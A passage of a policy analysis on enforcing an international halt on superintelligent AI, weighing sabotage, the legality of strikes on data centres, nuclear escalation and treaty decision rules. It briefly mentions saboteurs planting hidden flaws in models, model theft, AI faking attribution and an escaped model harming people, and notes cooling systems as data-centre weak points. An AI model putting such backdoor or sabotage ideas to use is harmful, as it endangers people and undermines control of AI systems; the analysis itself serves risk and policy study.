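The main precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Researchers discovered it in June 2010. News reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. That fits the estimate in *Refining MAIM* that Stuxnet affected about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration estimated the attack had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Other experts were more sceptical, because Iran quickly replaced the damaged machines and kept increasing its stock of enriched uranium. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the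 *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the attack may have helped Iran in the longer run by making it more careful about protecting its plants. By the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had roughly twice as many centrifuges as before the attack.

Iran also expanded its hacking forces. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks between 2011 and 2013 that disrupted the websites of 46 companies, mostly in American finance. None of these attacks led to war, and Stuxnet may not have caused them, since sanctions gave Iran another motive.

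Stuxnet broke Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but it did not completely stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage could achieve more against an AI programme under a chip embargo. Iran made its own centrifuges and could replace the broken ones, but few countries could replace embargoed AI chips. Sabotage and chip denial would therefore work much better together than either would alone.

Even so, the saboteurs would have to do far more damage than Stuxnet did. On the assumptions used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s needs 117 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If sabotage destroyed 11 percent of the chips at the start, the run would take about 131 days, a delay of two weeks. Saboteurs would have to destroy 90 percent of the chips to stretch the run to about three years.

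### Could sabotage disable an AI project?

Abecassis doubts that any form of sabotage could reach enough of a large project. Developers watch training closely and save copies as they go, so they can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts a run. Software that damages chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and operators could switch off the power before the software spread. Missiles or drones would have to hit many sites. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and the projects slowed down but continued, though Abecassis admits the sample is limited.

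Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That objection applies to destroying a whole national industry. Disabling one training run might take much less, although the developers could try again elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The best data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Many laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping ASI altogether. A rival that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on defence, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

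A delay is worth more in a race than in a halt, because a saboteur in a race can use the time to catch up. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts sabotage as serious if it sets the leader back by at least six months, and by the American officials' estimate, Stuxnet would easily have met that threshold. Members of a halt aren't trying to catch up, so they would have to use the time to tighten the embargo or negotiate. If each operation delayed a project by six months, holding it back for 20 years would take 40 successes in a row against a target that learned from every attack.

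Some methods that suit MAIM would be harmful in a halt. A defender of MAIM, commenting on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. In a halt, the theft would create another copy of the kind of model members wanted to keep out of circulation. Delaney notes that a saboteur could also insert hidden flaws into a model, or claim to have inserted them, so that its owner couldn't trust it with military work. But tampering with a powerful model might also make it harder to control, and members fear a loss of control above all.

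Sabotage would work best against a small country with a few hundred chips at one known site, no way to replace the chips and few skilled researchers. Losing most of the chips could set its project back by years. But a small site is hard to find, and saboteurs would have to act before training ended, because the owner could copy a finished model and run it elsewhere.

### How sabotage could lead to war

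Secrecy can help prevent escalation. If a government can't prove who damaged its data centre, or can pretend that nothing happened, it has less need to retaliate in public.

Secrecy makes sabotage a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a project may fail whether or not its owner knows who attacked it. They also say that if other communication fails, early attacks can tell a rival that it has crossed a line. But an attack can't easily stay hidden and also send that message. If engineers think their cooling system broke by accident, their government won't learn that it crossed a line. The MIRI draft is more open, since members must publish their reasons for a Protective Action.

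A target might also blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete. Washington could mistake a Russian operation for a Chinese one. In a halt led by the United States and China, a holdout might stage such an attack to turn the two against each other.

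Attacks can spread well beyond their targets. Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran, though it did them little harm. In 2017 Russia attacked Ukraine with the NotPetya malware, which spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to American officials. A data centre that trains AI may also serve hospitals and banks, and cutting its power could affect the surrounding region. If civilians died or the region lost power, the country attacked would be responding to that harm, even if the saboteur had not intended it.

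The threat of retaliation could deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A nuclear-armed holdout could adopt the same policy. Even a weaker holdout could retaliate against members' data centres, which would still be running existing AI models for their economies.

Sabotage could also distort both sides' judgement of who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both governments could believe they would win. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in their earlier response to MAIM that constant scrutiny and uncertain warnings could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

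Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It considers a state more likely to attack to protect its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise suggests that some governments could consider a risk of nuclear war worth taking to protect their sovereignty.

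Delaney gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds ASI | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage leads to restraint. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, but all would be extremely dangerous. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect one another, since China may hesitate if it expects the United States to escalate.

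A small holdout could do much less damage by retaliating, so the risk of a major war would come mainly from its allies. If the United States and China both joined the halt and kept their promise not to retaliate over each other's Protective Actions, few small holdouts would have an ally strong enough to worry either country.

### Putting sabotage under international control

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how states might move from threatening sabotage to sharing an off switch, a joint way to shut down dangerous AI work. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAIM, aims to combine the threat of sabotage with a shared off switch. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI computing into a small number of secure facilities. It would allow AI development up to agreed limits, which members could adjust, and could cut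 off access to its chips and models if someone broke those limits.

Each participating country would also have its own means of monitoring the work and stopping it, ranging from shared off switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. The proposal gives this power to countries as well as the organisation so that neither the organisation nor any single country could use the computing to dominate everyone else.

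The proposal responds to the weaknesses of ordinary inspection. It cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme employing about 40,000 people. Western intelligence badly underestimated the programme until defectors described it. AI could be even harder to monitor, because better training methods and improvements to finished models may together raise the useful output of the same hardware about tenfold a year. If the chips were gathered in known places, members would at least know what hardware they had to watch.

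This would solve several of MAIM's problems among participants, who could see the chips, stop a project without hacking into it, and know who had stopped it. But giving many countries a shutdown switch makes misuse more likely. If 20 countries each had a 1 percent chance per year of shutting down the system over an unrelated dispute, there would be an 18 percent chance each year that at least one did so. A country hosting one of the facilities might also seize it.

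The switch would cover only the chips that countries had agreed to hand over. A holdout would keep its own, and participants would have to rely again on espionage, sabotage and threats. Under the proposal, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union could start an open coalition and announce in advance, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what kinds of AI development might make them intervene. The main outsiders could then be the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, together they have most of the world's advanced chips, and they would be the hardest countries to sabotage safely.

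## Would military force be lawful, effective and containable?

If sabotage fails, members of a halt can seize or bomb the holdout's hardware. Without the Security Council's approval, bombing a data centre to prevent a future danger would probably be illegal. An attack could set a small project back by years if it destroyed chips the owner couldn't replace, but it would not eliminate a large AI industry. Members might contain a conflict with a weak state that lacks strong allies, but they could not count on doing so with a nuclear power.

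### Who proposes force, and on what terms

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed members to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that made large training runs less likely.

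Some readers thought Yudkowsky's article recommended nuclear strikes, and Vice covered it under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. He later explained that he supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Members would attack with conventional weapons, but the target might retaliate with nuclear ones. He thinks members should attack even if the target has threatened nuclear retaliation.

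Yudkowsky accepts that most arms treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance claiming a right to strike other countries would be extraordinary. He defends the idea by arguing that a ban could never work if it depended on every country joining voluntarily. He does not expect governments to adopt the plan.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position. They add that saving humanity would justify even a war if the target chose to escalate. They want members to state clearly in advance that they are ready to use force, so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

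*Article XII* of the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It* allows force under narrower conditions than the TIME article does. Building a large cluster would not be enough to justify an attack. Like MIRI's later version, the article makes force a last resort, requires credible evidence and a public explanation, and requires the action to end once the threat is over. Force must also be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker could not annex territory, occupy it permanently, change the government or seize resources.

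The protection for civilians is weaker. Members must limit harm to them and to essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves a lot to the attacking government's discretion. Article XII also does not mention that a target might retaliate with nuclear weapons, a possibility Yudkowsky addresses directly.

### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter bans using or threatening force against another state, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

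Article XII relies on self-defence, citing Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also use force just before an attack, which lawyers call pre-emption. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

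Preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later, has much less support. In 2004 a high-level panel advising the UN secretary-general concluded that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

Most attacks on ASI projects would be preventive, although Article XII describes them as pre-emptive. A training run that has just passed 10^24 FLOP poses no imminent threat to life, and ASI may be years away.

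Members could reply that waiting for an obvious threat would leave them no time to stop it. Some lawyers would be sympathetic. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed that whether an attack is imminent should depend partly on how much harm it would do and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. The British government later endorsed his principles. These might cover a project on the verge of ASI if members could show that this was their last chance to stop it, but that would be very hard to show because nobody knows how much computation ASI requires.

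A more basic flaw in the self-defence argument is that nobody is planning an attack. A company that trains a model for profit does not intend to harm other countries. If the model escaped and killed people, that would be a catastrophe, but not an armed attack by the company's government in any ordinary sense.

The legal defence of necessity fits ASI better. It can excuse a state that breaks a rule to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril". In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares think ASI built with current methods meets that standard, but few governments would agree. Even if they did, necessity cannot excuse breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, which lawyers generally take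 to include the ban on aggression.

The Security Council could make it lawful to use force against a state that refuses to join the halt. It can authorise force in response to any "threat to the peace", without waiting for an attack. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons such a threat, and it could do the same with ASI. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If the United States and China led the halt, they would not veto a strike on a small state that refused to join, but one of the other three might. Any of the five could also veto a resolution authorising force against itself.

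Recent meetings on Iran show the limits of the UN Security Council. In October 2026 Russia and China tried to stop it from discussing Iran's nuclear programme, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). They failed because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, but either could have vetoed a resolution authorising force.

The members' promise not to retaliate for each other's measured strikes cannot bind a country that never signed, because a treaty creates no duties for outsiders without their consent. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. If the strike were unlawful, the target could claim self-defense under Article 51 and ask its allies for help. The Charter bans threats of unlawful force too, so the clear public warning that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend might itself be illegal.

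None of this would necessarily stop a powerful member. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981 but imposed no sanctions. Iran's deputy ambassador complained in October 2026 that the Council had stayed silent about the American and Israeli attacks on his country, and the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. A more likely consequence for members would be losing the cooperation of the many governments they rely on to share intelligence and enforce export controls.

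### What strikes on Iraq and Syria achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Yudkowsky cites the attack as a precedent and thinks that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Historical research gives a less favourable picture. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction until the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Osirak would have been hard to use for bombs, because French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the attack and its cost rose from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed parts of Hamza's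 account, so those figures may be too high.

Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors discovered how much enrichment work it had hidden. Perhaps it would have built one sooner with a working reactor. But after Israel destroyed the reactor project, which outsiders could see, Iraq replaced it with an enrichment program that they largely missed.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets in Iraq over four days, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. American officials estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and never restarted it. If the inspectors had stayed, Western governments might have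 realised this before they went to war.

Syria is a better case for supporters of force. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it tried again. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, so Syria's government could avoid humiliation. Article XII would make such silence difficult, because it requires the attacker to publish its reasons at the start or as soon as security permits.

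### What strikes on Iran achieved

The 12-day campaign against Iran in June 2025 is the most relevant recent test. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early American intelligence assessment found it had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Later estimates of the delay were somewhat longer. According to Middle East Eye (2026), American agencies thought before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. By those estimates, the attack added three to nine months.

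In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The Miami Herald reported that after two months of fighting, American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon had not changed.

Iran's nuclear programme survived the June 2025 attacks much better than its buildings did. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant that inspectors had visited, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the agency had seen no sign of repairs.

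Iran may still have the uranium it had already enriched. Its last known stockpile contained 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent purity, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. With further enrichment, that could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months, although its guidelines call for a check every month.

The attack also interrupted an inspection. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has let inspectors into only one facility since the bombing, the Bushehr nuclear power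 plant, and refuses to discuss wider inspections while the United States threatens further attacks.

A similar loss of access could be worse for a halt. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by almost four-fifths in 17 months. A holdout working in secret would probably progress more slowly, but by the time inspectors returned, they might still be looking for a much smaller site.

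| Attack | What it destroyed | Effect on the programme | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | Disputed; may have speeded up weapons work | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Iraq, 1998 | Missile and other military sites | At least a year's delay to missile work, by American estimates | Inspectors stayed out for almost four years |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor under construction | Apparently permanent | No retaliation or known rebuilding |
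| Iran, June 2025 | Most known enrichment capacity | Three to nine months added | Inspectors lost track of the uranium; a larger war began eight months later |
| Iran, 2026 | Mainly military targets, with some further nuclear damage | No added delay in the first two months | Inspectors still shut out of the bombed nuclear sites in November |

Syria had one exposed site and depended on foreign help, whereas Iraq and Iran had thousands of trained people and governments that wanted to continue. Under a halt, a country with a few hundred imported chips would resemble Syria much more than Iran.

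### Attacks on data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain came from a nearby explosion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, it was the first confirmed military attack on one of the world's largest cloud companies. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region went offline.

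*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. An Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses Amazon's cloud for some tasks, but there is no public evidence that the attack interrupted them.

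A government can disable a large data centre with relatively cheap weapons because the cooling units and generators are outside. One analyst told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of the cooling could take a whole site offline. By contrast, the United States used its heaviest conventional bombs against Iran's most protected enrichment plant, which was deep inside a mountain.

However, taking a site offline sets a holdout back much less than destroying its chips. Suppose a holdout is halfway through a 117-day training run on 10,000 H100s when a drone destroys the cooling system. If repairs take two months, the run finishes two months late, because developers regularly save their progress. To do lasting damage, members would have to hit the halls where the chips are, and the chip embargo would have to keep the holdout from buying more, as it would after sabotage.

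The attacks also show how hard it would be to spare civilians. The laws of war permit attacks only on military objectives, which must contribute effectively to military action. A data centre that trains a commercial model for a civilian company might not qualify, however dangerous the model might become. If an army also used the data centre, the site would be easier to justify as a target, but its owner would be more likely to treat a strike as an act of war.

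### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Supporters of force rely heavily on nuclear precedents, but most differences between AI and nuclear projects make a strike on an AI project less decisive.

A strike cannot destroy a model if its owner has stored copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte in an eight-bit format, which fits on a portable drive. The owner could keep copies in several cities or give one to an ally. Iran could hide its enriched uranium but not duplicate it. Some copies are already beyond the reach of any strike, because anyone can download the weights of models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and develop them further.

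Chips are easy to move. An eight-chip H100 server weighs around 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh about 160 tonnes and fit on about 10 heavy trucks. The holdout would still need a new building with enough power, cooling and networking, which might take months to prepare. But a public threat gives it a reason to prepare one early, and the peaceful measures in the MIRI draft would give it time.

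AI training can also be spread across many sites. China's supply of Huawei 910C chips alone has the computing power of about 690,000 H100s. If members destroyed 98 percent of those chips, the remaining 2 percent would equal almost 14,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours. Members would have to search the country for the remaining chips, and by then they would be fighting a major war.

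Inspectors can identify enriched uranium by its radiation, but a server training prohibited AI can look much like one doing ordinary commercial work. Members would therefore be more likely to bomb the wrong site when enforcing an AI halt than when enforcing a ban on uranium enrichment.

Article XII mentions attacks on hardware and facilities, but not killing researchers. If members attacked only those targets, the people who designed a model would probably survive and could use their knowledge to start again. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. If members did the same to AI researchers, they would be killing civilian scientists over work that was legal where they lived.

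Countries can deter a rival from using a nuclear bomb it has already built, but if building ASI is itself the catastrophe, members of a halt agreement have to act before anyone builds it. That strengthens the argument for acting early, when the evidence and the legal case are weakest.

### Why war can look rational to both sides

War harms both sides, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes can't. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a state that is getting stronger may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't use its new strength later.

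In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year. The declining state gains by attacking now when:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today and *p*₂ is its chance next year. *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much states value next year compared with this one.

Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90 percent of this year. Holding all of it forever is then worth 10. The states are evenly matched today, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 2, or 3, to that state.

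- If the rising state's chance of winning will increase to 55 percent, it can offer enough this year to make peace worth up to 3.25. The declining state has no reason to attack.
- If the chance will jump to 80 percent, peace is worth at most 1. From next year the rising state could demand everything, and its rival would be too weak to gain by fighting. The declining state does better by attacking now.

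In the second case, both states would prefer a promise to keep sharing equally, which would give each 5 without a war. But nobody could make the rising state keep the promise once it had grown stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, finds the same danger in several kinds of conflict whenever power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

ASI could cause an extreme shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a better than even chance that a country which built ASI alone would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking promises, so they would have little reason to trust promises it made before building ASI. The essay concludes that a war to prevent such an advantage could look rational.

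A holdout that expects such an attack may see the same reason to strike first. Fearon shows that peace cannot last if the military advantage of striking first exceeds both sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He thinks such an advantage more often leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes more likely to end in fighting.

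Fearon also notes that a rising state may gain by limiting the source of its new strength, because it can then avoid being attacked. A holdout could do this by putting its chips under inspection, as the MIRI draft proposes. Inspection is more convincing than a promise to share the benefits of ASI, because members can count the chips today. It also suits members who fear losing control of ASI, since a promise to share its benefits would be worthless if nobody could control it.

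The risk of war also depends on how visible a build-up is. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that a fully visible military build-up should not cause a preventive war. The rising state knows that its rivals would see the build-up and attack before it grew stronger, so it doesn't start. War becomes likely when rivals are unsure what they are seeing. On this argument, members could probably deter a holdout from building a site with 100,000 chips without bombing it, but they would be much more likely to fight over a few smaller sites that they only suspected.

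### Could the fighting stay limited?

The June 2025 attack on Iran ended with a ceasefire after 12 days, and Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably call it limited when they cited it. It has since become a weaker precedent, because in February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, and their attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. US aims included destroying Iran's ballistic missiles as well as preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026).

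A preliminary peace deal in June did not settle the conflict. In July, American intelligence analysts thought continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position and described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In late August, Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the war was draining American military stocks, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026).

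Article XII would prohibit regime change and other broader military aims. But an attacker usually has practical reasons to expand its targets. It may need to destroy air defences to reach a data centre, and missiles that could be used to retaliate. Each of these strikes could count as necessary to the original mission, and the Executive Council would review them only afterwards.

Iran, Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear programmes. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, but the Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964. China tested its first bomb the following month.

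A strike on a nuclear power would not automatically start a nuclear war. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 they exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. That is some reassurance about a single strike, but neither country was trying to destroy an industry that the other considered vital to its future. A coalition determined to stop ASI could not accept a ceasefire that left the chips running, so it would have to keep attacking or give up.

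Data centres in a nuclear-armed country are also especially dangerous targets. As Kahn points out, the Pentagon's systems for directing its forces run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. If a nuclear power used its data centres in a similar way, it might mistake an attack on an AI project for an attempt to disable its military command systems before a larger attack. Its leaders would have to decide quickly how to respond, possibly with damaged communications.

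A nuclear-armed holdout could also threaten to use its weapons to deter members from attacking until it finished building ASI. If ASI then gave it the advantage it hoped for, it would never have to carry out the threat. Members would know this, so they would feel pressure to attack early, even though they would have better evidence if they waited.

### A bluff, or a greater danger?

Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal can argue that a determined holdout may defy the threat of force if members are not really willing to risk nuclear war, and that if they are willing, they may cause a catastrophe to prevent one that might never happen. Vice objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his own plan would start a nuclear war.

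Yudkowsky replies that extinction would be worse than a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. He argues that if members believe a data centre might kill everyone, they should destroy it even at some risk of retaliation. One reader who replied to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the whole dispute depended on how high the risk is. In that reader's view, most people would call the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 percent, but would support them if it were 50 percent or more.

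Probability of extinction is only part of the calculation, because the strike also has to work. Let *e* be the chance that this particular project causes extinction if members leave it alone, and *s* the chance that a strike permanently prevents that. Let *q* be the chance that the strike starts a full nuclear war. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. That is about five-eighths of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, if:

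*s* × *e* > *q* × 5/8

The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war at which a strike would still pass this test.

| Chance that the project causes extinction | If the strike has a 50% chance of preventing it | If the strike has a 10% chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 76% | 15% |

Someone who also counts future generations would accept higher risks, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. But the table shows that strikes that merely delay a project are hard to defend. A leader who thought a project had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction could accept only a 1.6 percent risk of nuclear war if the strike would probably fail.

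The relevant risk is also that of a single project, which may be far smaller than the risk from AI as a whole. Developers had trained at least 50 models above the MIRI draft's limit by mid-2025, and none came close to causing extinction. Bombing a nuclear power over a model like DeepSeek-V3 would fail the test on almost any assumptions. Supporters could answer that members have to enforce the limit early because nobody can identify the dangerous run in advance. That is a good reason for inspections and embargoes, which can be mistaken without killing many people, but a much weaker reason to risk nuclear war.

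Yudkowsky also argues that a clear threat makes war less likely. He blames both world wars on countries that failed to make clear what would cause them to fight. He thinks that if members were going to attack a Russian data centre whatever Russia threatened, it would be far better for Russia to know. That would hold even if the members were mistaken about AI, because Russia would still need to know what they would do.

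He is right that secrecy about a firm intention would be dangerous. But the First World War also suggests that clear communication can't solve a commitment problem, even though it can correct a misunderstanding. Fearon points out that German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Russia could not have removed that fear by explaining its intentions, since it would have had every reason to change them once it was stronger.

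Announcing a willingness to use force may not show that the threat is serious, because leaders who are bluffing have the same reason to sound determined as leaders who mean it. In one of Fearon's models, a state can announce how willing it is to fight before bargaining begins. If the state gives up nothing by making the announcement, the risk of war doesn't change, because the other side learns nothing from it. A coalition would send a more informative signal by giving up its own development of advanced AI, which would be a large sacrifice if it did not believe in the danger.

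## Would members carry out their threats, and what if a founder leaves?

Giving up advanced AI would show that members take the danger seriously, but not that any one of them would accept losses to punish a holdout. Under the MIRI draft, a single determined state can act quickly, but the coalition as a whole can easily deadlock. The draft also has no reliable way to make the United States or China comply if either decides to leave. Chips that stop working without other governments' permission might provide one, but nobody has built them yet.

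### Why members might leave punishment to others

Every member benefits when someone stops a holdout, but whoever acts pays for it in lost trade, retaliation or war. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose any one of *N* members could stop a holdout at a cost of *c*, and each member loses *v* if nobody does. If the members are alike and cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody acts is:

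(*c*/*v*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If acting does a member half as much harm as it prevents, two members will both hold back 25 percent of the time. With 10 members, the chance that nobody acts rises to 46 percent. If acting does only a tenth as much harm as it prevents, the chance is 1 percent with two members and about 8 percent with 10.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because real governments can talk to each other and share the work. A government that expects ASI to kill everyone would also see almost any other loss as small by comparison. Members that doubt the danger and joined for trade benefits or to avoid sanctions are the most likely to hold back. The holdout's allies may hold back too.

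Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have shown this kind of reluctance. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, even though the United States had publicly accused several members of violations. Governments also hesitated in 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people a year after Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. The British parliament voted against joining a military response, and Obama asked Congress for approval instead of ordering a strike. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons, so even a doubtful threat can achieve something.

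### How the MIRI draft divides the decisions

The draft restricts chip sales to non-Parties, but members may choose whether to take harsher measures. If the Executive Council finds that a member has broken the agreement, it can order that member to give up AI hardware, but no other member is required to enforce the order. The Executive Council can "call for" sanctions and "recommend" Protective Actions, but it cannot require them. The UN Security Council, by contrast, can impose sanctions that every UN member is legally bound to apply.

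Scher and colleagues require consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions. They do not define "proactive", but it presumably covers a finding that someone broke the rules. The United States and China could therefore each veto most collective decisions, but not the use of force.

| Decision | Who decides | If one founder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a challenge inspection | Executive Council | No inspection |
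| Find that a member broke the agreement | Executive Council | No finding |
| Keep an emergency change to the training limit beyond 30 days | Executive Council | The change lapses |
| Take a Protective Action | Any one Party | The action can go ahead |
| Find that a Protective Action was unjustified | Executive Council, afterwards | No finding |

Suppose Chinese intelligence sees signs of a hidden data centre in a member state friendly to Washington. China asks for a challenge inspection, and the United States refuses. Even if Washington agreed, the suspected country would have to approve the inspectors. China cannot get an official finding without American consent, so it must either drop the matter or act alone, possibly with a missile strike that the American veto would not prevent.

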